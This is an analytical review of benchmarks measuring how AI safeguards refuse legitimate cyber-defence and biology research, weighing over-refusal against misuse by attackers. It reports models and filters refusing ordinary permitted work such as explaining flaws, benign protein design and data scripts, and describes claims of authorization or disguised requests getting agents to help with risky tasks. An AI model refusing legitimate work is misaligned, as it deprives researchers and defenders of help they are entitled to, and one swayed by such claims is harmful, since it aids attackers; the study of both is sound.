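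The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, which placed it between two OpenAI models released in March and April. The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened since July.

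Measuring the gap between models in months obscures large differences between tasks. In August, eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On a test of building working attacks from flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Because attackers could download GLM-5.3, a filter that blocked requests to find flaws would have kept little from them, but one that blocked requests to exploit flaws would have kept more.

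British and American government testers found a similar difference in July when they examined an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so the comparison includes the abilities that a filter withholds, which makes it useful for estimating *H*.

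#### What a delay is worth

Even if an open-weight model will catch up in six months, defenders can use the time. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. By late September, these Anthropic researchers judged that models with similar abilities and no meaningful safeguards "have now arrived". The episode is evidence that a delay can be valuable, but only if defenders have access during it, so a filter that blocks defenders as well as attackers loses much of the benefit.

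The effort of removing an open-weight model's safeguards could extend the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. In cybersecurity, attackers may not need to remove much, since AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. Price is no obstacle either. A long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with a closed Claude model and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

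Attackers need more than an exploit to cause harm. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) notes that a hacker would also need to set up a website for victims to visit, one of several steps between finding a flaw and causing harm.

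Saxe wrote in July that AI had mostly improved existing attack methods and had not caused a crisis. Lambert went further, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because people who find flaws to fix them also disclose them.

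Wide access will favour defenders only if they can act on what they learn. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a disagreement about this. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, says that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls that overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face itself successfully used GLM-5.2 as a substitute to help it respond to a breach, which suggests that a refusal hinders a technically skilled defender less than it would hinder a hospital with a small IT staff.

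#### Why biology may be different

Saxe's argument is about cybersecurity, and AISI warns against using its cyber tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. Some evidence suggests that substitutes exist in biology too. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, also an open-weight model, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and closed models have improved greatly since 2025. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable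 elsewhere, *H* is still large.

The harm may also be irreversible. A company can often restore its computers from backups and fix the flaw that let an intruder in, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release. A few months' delay may help less than in cybersecurity, because a new vaccine usually takes longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. But if the worst outcome is a pandemic, *H* could remain thousands of times larger than *B* even after a generous allowance for substitutes, and the rule would still favour blocking many honest biologists.

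That justification may not last. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If an open-weight model became as capable as closed models in dangerous areas of biology, a closed provider's filter would prevent much less harm, but its refusals would still hinder legitimate researchers who depended on that provider.

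## Cybersecurity experiments on requests from real defenders

Only tests can show how often safeguards really block defenders, and in cybersecurity the results depend heavily on the model and the task.

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), an early test from Meta, proposed measuring how often a model refuses harmless prompts, which it called the false refusal rate. The researchers wrote "borderline" prompts about cybersecurity, including cyber defence, that looked suspicious but were harmless. Several models refused fewer than 15 percent of them. CodeLlama-70B, a model specialised in programming, refused 70 percent, although it refused requests for help with attacks at about the same rate as other leading models. Its extra caution seems to have hindered legitimate users a lot while stopping few additional attackers.

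Later test sets adopted the idea of weighing safety against usefulness, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). But Bhatt and colleagues wrote their prompts to look suspicious, so the rates they measured may not apply to the questions defenders ask at work.

### Questions from a student competition

In March 2026, researchers at Scale AI published *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which used questions from people defending live computer systems. The questions came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams keep a network running while professional attackers try to break in. The researchers analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one question and one answer from one of three models released in 2024.

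| Conversations | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The researchers treated every refusal as a mistake because every question came from a sanctioned defensive competition. That is reasonable for most of the questions, but a legitimate user can still ask for something close to an attack. For example, the paper's appendix includes a request for a tool, meant for training competitors, that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. A provider might hesitate to help with that even if it believed the user.

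Each conversation seems to have involved only one model, so comparing the models is fair only if each received a similar mix of questions.

The differences in refusal rates between tasks partly match the overlap between defensive and offensive knowledge, which is small for log analysis and large for malware analysis. System hardening had the highest refusal rate, even though it requires less offensive knowledge than malware analysis. That rate may be based on very few prompts, since 7 refusals out of 16 would produce it.

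How the researchers sorted the questions also affects the rate for log analysis. They assigned each question to the first category whose keywords it contained, and they checked log analysis last. A student's question about how to search the logs for signs of a breach would therefore have counted as incident response. Only questions with no keywords from the other seven categories could count as log analysis, and these were probably the least suspicious ones.

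The researchers also set out to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which might have shown whether refusals hurt the teams' performance. The paper doesn't report the result.

### How the study counted refusals

Software identified the refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. The paper defines refusals as outright refusals, refusals with an explanation, and vague answers that avoid useful detail, and includes all three in its 12.2 percent figure. In a blog post, however, Campbell, one of the study's lead authors, counts vague answers separately from the 12.2 percent. The published list of phrases doesn't show which description is correct, because searching for those phrases would not detect vagueness itself.

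Some of the phrases, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", could also appear in a helpful answer, and a single match was enough to count as a refusal. If a model gave a student full instructions for finding potentially malicious files, the software would have recorded a refusal. Answers about malware are especially likely to contain these phrases, so the 34.3 percent refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high.

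Three of the researchers checked the software by labelling 200 answers themselves. They agreed well with one another, but the software marked 50 percent of the answers as refusals, while a majority of the three researchers marked only 35 percent that way. The researchers concluded that their published rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion is doubtful. The software marked only 12.2 percent of all the answers as refusals, so a sample in which it marked half must have contained an unusually large share of marked answers. The software and the human majority agreed on 80 percent of the sample. Together, these percentages imply that the software wrongly marked 35 of its 100 refusals and missed 5 among the other 100 answers. If the same error rates applied to the whole dataset, about 189 of the 291 recorded refusals would be real and the software would have missed about 105 others, for a total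 of 294. This calculation is rough because the estimate of missed refusals depends on only five answers. But it suggests that the overall rate may be about right even though the software often misjudged which answers were refusals, which makes the comparisons between groups less reliable than the total.

### Whether attack vocabulary causes refusals

In the study's best-known result, the models refused 30.5 percent of the prompts that contained at least one of 11 words common in discussions of attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". They refused 11.2 percent of the other prompts, so the ratio between the two rates was 2.72.

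The paper calls the second group "semantically equivalent neutral requests", but the researchers sorted the students' existing prompts by keyword rather than writing matched pairs. The two groups may therefore differ in what the students wanted as well as in how they worded it. Someone who writes "payload" may be more likely to want working attack code. To isolate the effect of the word, the researchers would have had to give the same model the same request with and without that word.

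Attack vocabulary was also rare. The paper's percentages are enough to calculate its share of the prompts:

(12.2 − 11.2) / (30.5 − 11.2) ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent.

The published rates are consistent with 36 refusals among the 118 prompts with attack vocabulary and 255 among the other 2,272. By this calculation, about 88 percent of the refusals were for prompts with none of the 11 words. If the models had refused the 118 prompts at the same rate as the rest, the overall refusal rate would have fallen only from 12.2 to 11.2 percent.

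The researchers looked for a better explanation by training classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. One classifier used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Another used only the attack words and any claims of authorization. The researchers scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a random answered one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The classifier using embeddings scored 0.827, and the one using attack words and authorization claims scored 0.572.

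The refused prompts also resembled one another. On average, the models refused 32.7 percent of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3 percent of the ten closest to an answered prompt.

The researchers inferred that models refuse a prompt because its meaning is close to that of harmful content. Their results are good evidence that something broader than the 11 words explains most refusals. But keywords scored low partly because they were rare. By the counts above, attack words appeared in about 12 percent of refused prompts and 4 percent of answered ones, so a classifier that used only their presence could not score above about 0.54, however strongly the words affected the few prompts that contained them. The study also included no harmful requests, so the researchers could not measure whether refused prompts were closer to harmful requests than answered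 prompts were. They acknowledge that it is still unclear what the boundary represents.

### Comparing defence with attack

The competition study included no attack requests, so it can't show that models refuse defence more often than attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models on both attack and defence tasks. The attack tasks were 39 challenges from hacking contests, in which the model had to break into a test system or solve a similar puzzle. The defence tasks were 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. The model answered these mainly by searching the company's security records. Each model attempted every task three times.

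| Model | Refusals in 117 hacking attempts | Refusals in 93 investigation attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 |

Safeguards do not appear to treat defenders worse than attackers in this kind of defensive work. The researchers counted any refusal in the investigations, even if the model went on to answer correctly, but counted a refusal in the hacking challenges only if the attempt failed. The true gap in refusals may therefore be slightly larger than the table shows.

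The comparison has weaknesses, though. The two sets of tasks differ in subject and difficulty, and searching records requires very little offensive knowledge, so these investigations should be easy for a safeguard to recognise as harmless. The investigation is also an old public exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about half of the points when given only the questions, presumably because it had learned some of the answers in training. A responder in a live incident would bring unfamiliar evidence and might have to reverse-engineer the attacker's program.

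### Finding and reproducing flaws

Current safeguards block much more when the defensive work involves software flaws. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) made three requests about each of 430 known vulnerabilities. The model had to find and explain the flaw, then produce a demonstration that triggered it, and finally build a working attack. Each request started a new session, so a refusal at one stage did not affect the next.

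The researchers always counted explanations as safe and working attacks as risky. For the demonstrations, three security experts used a four-level scale to rate how much more work it would take to turn each one into an attack, and the researchers counted the lower two levels as safe. This produced 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky about 82 percent of the time, so some labels are debatable.

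The researchers checked the scale by giving two open-weight models a working demonstration and asking for an attack. For flaws at the highest level, one model succeeded in 26 of 27 attempts with the demonstration and 15 of 27 without it. The demonstrations helped the models much less at the lower two levels.

Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration or an attack, including all 157 demonstrations that the experts had rated as lower risk. These five refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe requests overall. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate because it refused only 5 of the 430 requests to explain a flaw. Opus 5.5 had the highest rate and refused nearly half of those requests (209, calculated from the published rate), even though code reviewers routinely explain flaws.

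The same responses from Astra give very different over-refusal rates depending on which requests count as safe. Astra wrongly refused about 1 percent of safe requests if only explanations count as safe, and 28 percent under the experts' standard. The rate rises to 51 percent if every demonstration counts as safe, a standard that someone who accepted Anley's argument about reproducing flaws might prefer.

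The two other closed models answered some requests for demonstrations but were poor at separating the dangerous ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused about 4 percent of the lower-risk demonstrations and 13 percent of the higher-risk ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk demonstrations (93.0 percent) than the higher-risk ones (75.8 percent). This is the only result in these tests that resembles the claim that safeguards are worse than indiscriminate. A possible explanation is that Opus 4.8's filter is especially sensitive to memory corruption, because the experts' lowest level includes many demonstrations that merely crash a program by corrupting its memory.

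Some blocks also came late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (pieces of text) before a refusal, so a defender could lose a lot of work. A late block doesn't always stop an attacker either. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra produced a working demonstration or attack before the refusal.

Provider-side filters caused 99.5 percent of the closed models' refusals. The Scale AI study looked for phrases of refusal in the text of 2024 models' answers, so its findings about wording may have little bearing on the filters that defenders now face. When the filter on Opus 5.5 flags a request, the older Opus 5 takes over. Saebo and colleagues stopped the test at that point and recorded a refusal. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's recorded refusals were of this kind, so some users would have received a useful answer from Opus 5.

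Each of the three open-weight models refused at most 10 of the 1,290 requests. They also correctly completed a larger share of the safe requests than the closed models, at 62 to 68 percent, partly because the closed models so often gave no answer. But these models also help attackers. In a separate test of 1,849 misuse prompts, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) found that the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44 percent of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent.

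Saebo and colleagues ran each request only once per model. This makes smaller differences uncertain but matters little for a model that refused every demonstration.

### Reverse engineering without the source code

Malware analysts usually have only the compiled program, not its source code. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models work without source code. They wrote 19 programs, including games, device firmware and simulated malware, and compiled them into 262 versions. For the malware, the model had to undo the program's effects without damaging the user's data.

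GPT-6 Astra was the best of the eight publicly available models, but it produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 versions. The researchers attribute the missing results to frequent refusals on cybersecurity grounds, which they say raise doubts about Astra's practical value for reverse engineering.

The pattern of refusals was unexpected. None of Astra's attempts at the games or the firmware produced a gradable result, but many of its attempts at the malware did. Games and firmware made up 70 of the 81 missing results, which implies that at least 53 of the 64 malware versions were gradable. The firmware task resembled an attack because the model had to take control of a locked device, but the games only required it to find hidden features that players could not reach in normal play.

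Astra's filter may respond to the methods that a task requires, or it may classify malware removal as defensive. If it mainly reacted to alarming subjects, it should have blocked the malware task first. The 34.3 percent refusal rate for malware analysis in the 2024 models may therefore no longer apply.

### Whether it helps to claim authorization

In the student competition, defenders who indicated that they were authorized seemed more likely to be refused as a result. The models refused 21.8 percent of the prompts that contained a sign of authorization, such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), and 11.6 percent of the others. *Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests that such signs may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or that the models may have learned that attackers often make the same claim.

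The groups may also differ in other ways. The researchers' list of signs included "pentest", short for penetration test, an authorized attack on a client's systems. Students who used that word may have been asking for more offensive help. The list also included "our network", which many people would write without meaning to claim authority.

To address this, the researchers had the prompts rewritten without the signs of authorization, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. The group contained roughly 130 prompts, calculated from the published rates, so the drop amounts to about ten refusals. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The appendix describes rewriting the prompts that the models had refused. If the researchers retried only those, the rate could not have risen. They do not report retrying the unchanged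 prompts, which would have shown how many refusals disappeared without any rewriting.

The models refused 50.0 percent of prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorization, compared with 28.7 percent of prompts with attack vocabulary alone. This is the most striking result, but it has the weakest support. The published percentages are consistent with 5 refusals out of 10 and 31 out of 108. With only ten prompts in the first group, the 95 percent confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from about 19 to 81 percent, so the real effect could be large or absent.

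Campbell also reports that the models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage from an attack already under way. He gives no figures, and says this effect disappeared if the prompt also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization.

Newer models differ in how they respond to such claims. Saebo and colleagues added context to requests about 50 of their vulnerabilities, presenting the user as a student, a member of a security team, a penetration tester or a researcher running a benchmark. Three of the five models they tested hardly changed. Opus 5.5 became less helpful, especially when the user was presented as a student. It answered 39 of the 73 safe requests without added context and between 27 and 37 with it, depending on the context.

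By contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra refused less often when the user gave context, but only on the risky requests. It refused 42 of 77 without context and between 16 and 39 with it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a separate study of web vulnerabilities, where a claim of legitimate security testing could persuade AI agents to help. That is a reason to give such claims less weight, but not to treat an honest explanation as a sign of danger.

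Verified access may help defenders more than a claim in the prompt does. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the hacking challenges rose from 9.4 to 87.2 percent after OpenAI verified the account that Kassianik and colleagues used. Other changes between the two runs may explain part of the increase.

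## Biology experiments that give models research tasks

Biologists increasingly give AI models whole research tasks, such as designing a protein or analysing a set of gene sequences. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often models refuse such tasks and, unlike the student cyber-defence competition, included dangerous tasks for comparison. Some widely used models refused a large share of legitimate biology. The experiments show less clearly whether the models can separate defence from attack, because the answer depends on which tasks the researchers counted as dangerous. In one experiment, those included what looks like an early step in developing an antitoxin.

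### Protein design with safe and dangerous targets

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested how 19 models responded to requests for help with protein research as the subject became more dangerous. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in a set describe the same task, such as designing an enzyme or predicting a protein's structure, but name different targets:

- The benign prompt names a human protein from a database of possible drug targets.
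- The borderline prompt names a protein from a pathogen that laboratories handle under strict precautions, or one that the World Health Organization lists as a priority.
- The dual-use prompt names a toxin, or a protein from a pathogen under the tightest controls.

In nine of the 47 sets, the task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a particular target. In the published example, the benign target is a human protein, the borderline target comes from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the dual-use target is a toxin made by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. An antitoxin researcher needs the kind of help requested in this dual-use prompt.

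The prompts in this set differ in more than the target. The dual-use prompt asks for tighter binding, names different design software and calls the toxin a "select agent", the US legal term for pathogens and toxins whose possession the government regulates. That label alone could trigger a filter.

The researchers sent each prompt to each model five times, with a short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. AI judges sorted the answers into five classes: full help, partial help, indirect refusals (which deflect the request or answer a narrower one), direct refusals, and answers with no real content.

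The paper's methods section counts direct refusals and empty answers as refusals, but its main results count direct and indirect refusals. The table below uses the definition from the main results. The choice matters for a few models. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, refused 42.1 percent of the dual-use prompts under that definition but 31.0 percent under the one in the methods section. Anthropic's models refused every dual-use prompt directly, so their rate is 100 percent under both.

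| Model | Benign, % refused | Borderline, % refused | Dual-use, % refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 | 15.7 | 42.1 |
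| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 |
| Nine other models | 0 to 2.6 | 0 to 2.6 | 0 to 8.9 |

Anthropic's four models together refused 43.8 percent of the benign prompts, compared with 12.9 percent for the other companies' models. They refused all of the dual-use prompts, compared with 25.2 percent for the other companies' models. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 account for most of the other companies' benign refusals. The remaining 13 models refused an average of about 1.6 percent of the benign prompts, calculated from each model's rate.

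After adjusting for the type of task and the danger of the target, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with an Anthropic model. The estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval: about 6 to 78) because only four of the models came from Anthropic.

### Where Anthropic's refusals came from

The judges attributed 99.8 percent of Anthropic's refusals to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter produced most of these refusals, and that their results describe Anthropic's service as a whole rather than what its models learned in training. Consistent with this inference, *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4 refused a DNA design task more than half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.0 never refused it.

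To test whether the instruction given to the model made a difference, the researchers tried four alternatives to the original on 36 of the prompts and five of the models. Telling the model that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7 percent of the benign prompts with this instruction and 41.7 percent with the original. Only 12 of the prompts were benign, so a change on two or three of them could explain the whole difference. Still, the result agrees with the cyber experiments, in which an unverified claim of authorization rarely helped a defender with a harmless request.

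Other companies' models responded more to instructions. Amazon's Nova Pro refused almost nothing until the researchers told it to decline anything that might help someone make a biological weapon. It then refused 86.7 percent of the prompts. A hospital or laboratory that builds a tool on such a model can instruct it to be stricter, but an instruction probably can't loosen a filter like Anthropic's.

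Refusal rates also varied by type of task, even when the target was harmless. For human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1 percent of requests to predict a structure, 33.9 percent of requests to design a binder and 83.6 percent of requests to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a human protein more stable, although the test included only three such prompts.

The researchers included requests for ordinary data-processing scripts as a control and expected almost no refusals. Anthropic's models refused 27.0 percent of these requests even for human proteins. GPT-5.5 refused 97 percent of them across all three levels of danger, but only 57 percent of the requests for structure predictions. A protein researcher who switched from one company's models to the other's could therefore lose help with one part of a project while gaining it with another.

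### The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7

Anthropic's safeguards became much stricter between Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.3 percent of the benign prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 76.6 percent. Going by the most common result across the five attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

Of those 23 prompts, 21 concerned harmless human proteins. These 21 included eight of the test's nine benign requests for a binder, so a drug researcher who had relied on Opus 4.6 to design binders would have found Opus 4.7 nearly useless for that work.

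Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so Weidener and colleagues conclude that the change hindered legitimate research without improving safety. But their test could not have shown an improvement, because Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt at the top level and in a separate set of openly harmful requests. Anthropic may have widened the filter to catch attackers who disguise what they want, and this experiment included no disguised requests.

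SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes users' complaints that the stricter filter flagged tasks in computational structural biology and ordinary software development.

Anthropic's next version, Claude Opus 4.8, refused less often, but its refusal rate did not fall to the earlier level. It refused 57 percent of the benign prompts in late May 2026, according to the public leaderboard for the test, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*. Two of the three AI judges had changed by then, but this should have little effect on the comparison if most of the refusals were filter blocks, which the researchers recorded without using the judges.

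### Youden's J and the antitoxin problem

A refusal rate is a poor measure of safety on its own, since a model can get a high one by refusing everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that subtracts a test's false-positive rate from the share of true cases it catches. In their main version,

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts.

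A model would score 1 if it refused every dual-use prompt and no benign prompts, and 0 if it refused both equally often. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6 percent of all prompts but scored only 0.04, because it refused prompts about harmless targets almost as often as those about dangerous ones. Claude Opus fell from 0.67 in version 4.6 to 0.23 in version 4.7. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79.

This version of the index makes sense only if a good model would refuse the dual-use prompts. But the researchers assigned prompts such as the toxin binder to that level because of their target, not their purpose, and they describe the dual-use prompts as having a legitimate research context.

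Suppose all nine dual-use binder prompts are countermeasure work. A model that answered those nine and every benign prompt, but refused the other 38 dual-use prompts, would score 38/47 on the index, or about 0.81. If it also refused the nine, it would score a perfect 1, so refusing to help antitoxin researchers would raise its score.

The researchers also calculated J with a different set of dangerous prompts, which they call the should-refuse set. Its 15 prompts are all open requests for practical help in making something more harmful, and the researchers excluded anything with a defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. Because this version leaves out the dual-use prompts, it neither rewards nor penalises a model for refusing antitoxin work.

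The last column of the next table gives each model's refusal rate on the should-refuse set minus its refusal rate on the dual-use prompts, calculated from the published figures. This calculation counts every dual-use prompt as legitimate.

| Model | Should-refuse set, % refused | J, dual-use minus benign | J, should-refuse minus benign | Should-refuse minus dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100.0 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
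| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 89.3 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Grok 4.20 leads on both of the researchers' versions but does much worse in the last column because it refused most of the dual-use prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3 Super do poorly on the main version but well in the last column because they answered most of those prompts.

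The last column isn't a fair measure of quality either, because some dual-use tasks, such as making a toxin more stable, could clearly help an attacker. A fair index would need experts to decide which dual-use prompts a model should answer. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has done this, so we can't tell from their results how many dual-use refusals were mistakes. The benign refusals are much easier to call mistakes, since the targets are ordinary human proteins.

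A low refusal rate can also make a model look more useful than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17.0 percent of the dual-use prompts but gave full help with 16.2 percent. Most of its other answers left out substantial parts of the task. The researchers did not assess whether these partial answers would be enough for someone doing the work.

### Research tasks with hidden hazards

An attacker who knows about the filters is unlikely to ask openly for something harmful, so *BioSecBench-Refusal* tested disguised requests. Fourteen experts wrote 61 "Routine" tasks based on published research, and 46 "Red-Team" tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. A model can recognise the hazard only by analysing the material supplied with the task.

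The researchers ran ten models as agents, which can open files, run software and work through many steps. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Six models ran with two harnesses each and the other four with one, which made 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

In one Routine task, which resembles antivenom research, the user asks the agent to design short proteins that would attach to a toxin from cobra venom. In a Red-Team task, the user asks for help producing a toxic protein, but the wording doesn't indicate that it is toxic. A filter that looked only for alarming words would block the antivenom work and allow the user to get help producing the toxin. The researchers use these two tasks to illustrate their design, and the paper doesn't report refusal rates for either.

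The configurations refused between 7 and 74 percent of Routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of Red-Team tasks. Nearly all of them refused Routine tasks more often. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both.

Filters again caused most of the refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of the Routine tasks and the model itself declined 4 percent. The true rates may be slightly higher than the published ones, because about a tenth of runs produced no usable result and the researchers counted those runs as unblocked.

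#### How the hazards affect the comparison

The test's design is probably part of the reason these results seem to support the claim that safeguards treat legitimate researchers worse than attackers. The experts wrote the Red-Team tasks without obvious warning words, while many of the Routine tasks contained such words.

Models are much more likely to refuse requests that openly state a harmful aim. Weidener and colleagues also tested six of the ten models, and each refused at least 96 percent of the should-refuse set. Current safeguards therefore appear to refuse legitimate biologists less often than careless attackers, but more often than attackers who disguise their requests well. Disguising a request well takes some knowledge of biology, and attackers with that knowledge may need less help from a model.

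The researchers offer the Routine tasks as a way to measure how strict a safeguard is, and they don't claim that a good model would answer every one. Refusing a Routine task is a false positive if the user is legitimate, but it isn't necessarily an over-refusal by the researchers' standard. Many of the tasks are also ordinary research rather than protective work.

Models refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, and the gap widened from biosafety level 1 to level 3. Laboratories use four of these levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms, but the test had too few level 4 tasks to judge. If this pattern holds outside the test, it will particularly affect people who develop countermeasures, because they often have to study dangerous organisms.

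#### Whether the filters react to words

Configurations that refused more of the Routine tasks also refused more of the Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers concluded that the surface text of the request triggered both kinds of refusal. They suggest that filters react to words such as "pathogen", or technical phrases such as "protein expression", without assessing the biology.

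That is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. A strict filter will block more of both sets than a lenient one, so large differences in strictness between companies would produce a high correlation even if no filter reacted to particular words. The 16 configurations also came from only four companies, so they provide much less evidence than 16 independent ones would.

The protein experiment gives some reason to think the filters respond to more than the name of a dangerous organism. Anthropic's refusal rate for harmless human proteins ranged from 10 to 100 percent depending on the task, so its filter may respond to the kind of work requested. But each kind of work has its own vocabulary, so keywords could still explain the pattern, as Weidener and colleagues accept.

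### Letting the model judge the danger

A model that analysed the biology might do better than a filter that relied on wording. To investigate this, *BioSecBench-Refusal* gave the agents the same tasks but, instead of having them do the work, asked them to decide whether to accept or refuse each task on biosecurity grounds and give a reason. Refusing a Red-Team task counted as correct only if the agent also named at least one danger that a human reviewer had identified.

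GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the Red-Team tasks this way, compared with 13 percent when they were asked to do the work. With three attempts at each of the 46 tasks, refusals rose from 18 to between 20 and 27.

GPT-5.5 also refused more legitimate research when it had to judge the tasks. With one of its harnesses, it refused 20 percent of the Routine tasks. The filter had already blocked another 40 percent, so the model refused a third of the tasks that reached it. When it was only asked to do the work, it had refused 4 percent of the Routine tasks. The instruction to judge tasks may therefore have made the model more cautious in general rather than better at recognising danger. The researchers call their results preliminary because the filters left so few decisions to the models.

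A later test offers better evidence that reasoning can help. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, by the biological data company LatchBio, gives results from the same benchmark, which LatchBio had helped create. Of the models LatchBio had tested, only Grok 4.6 both refused more than half of the Red-Team tasks and answered more than half of the Routine ones. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself.

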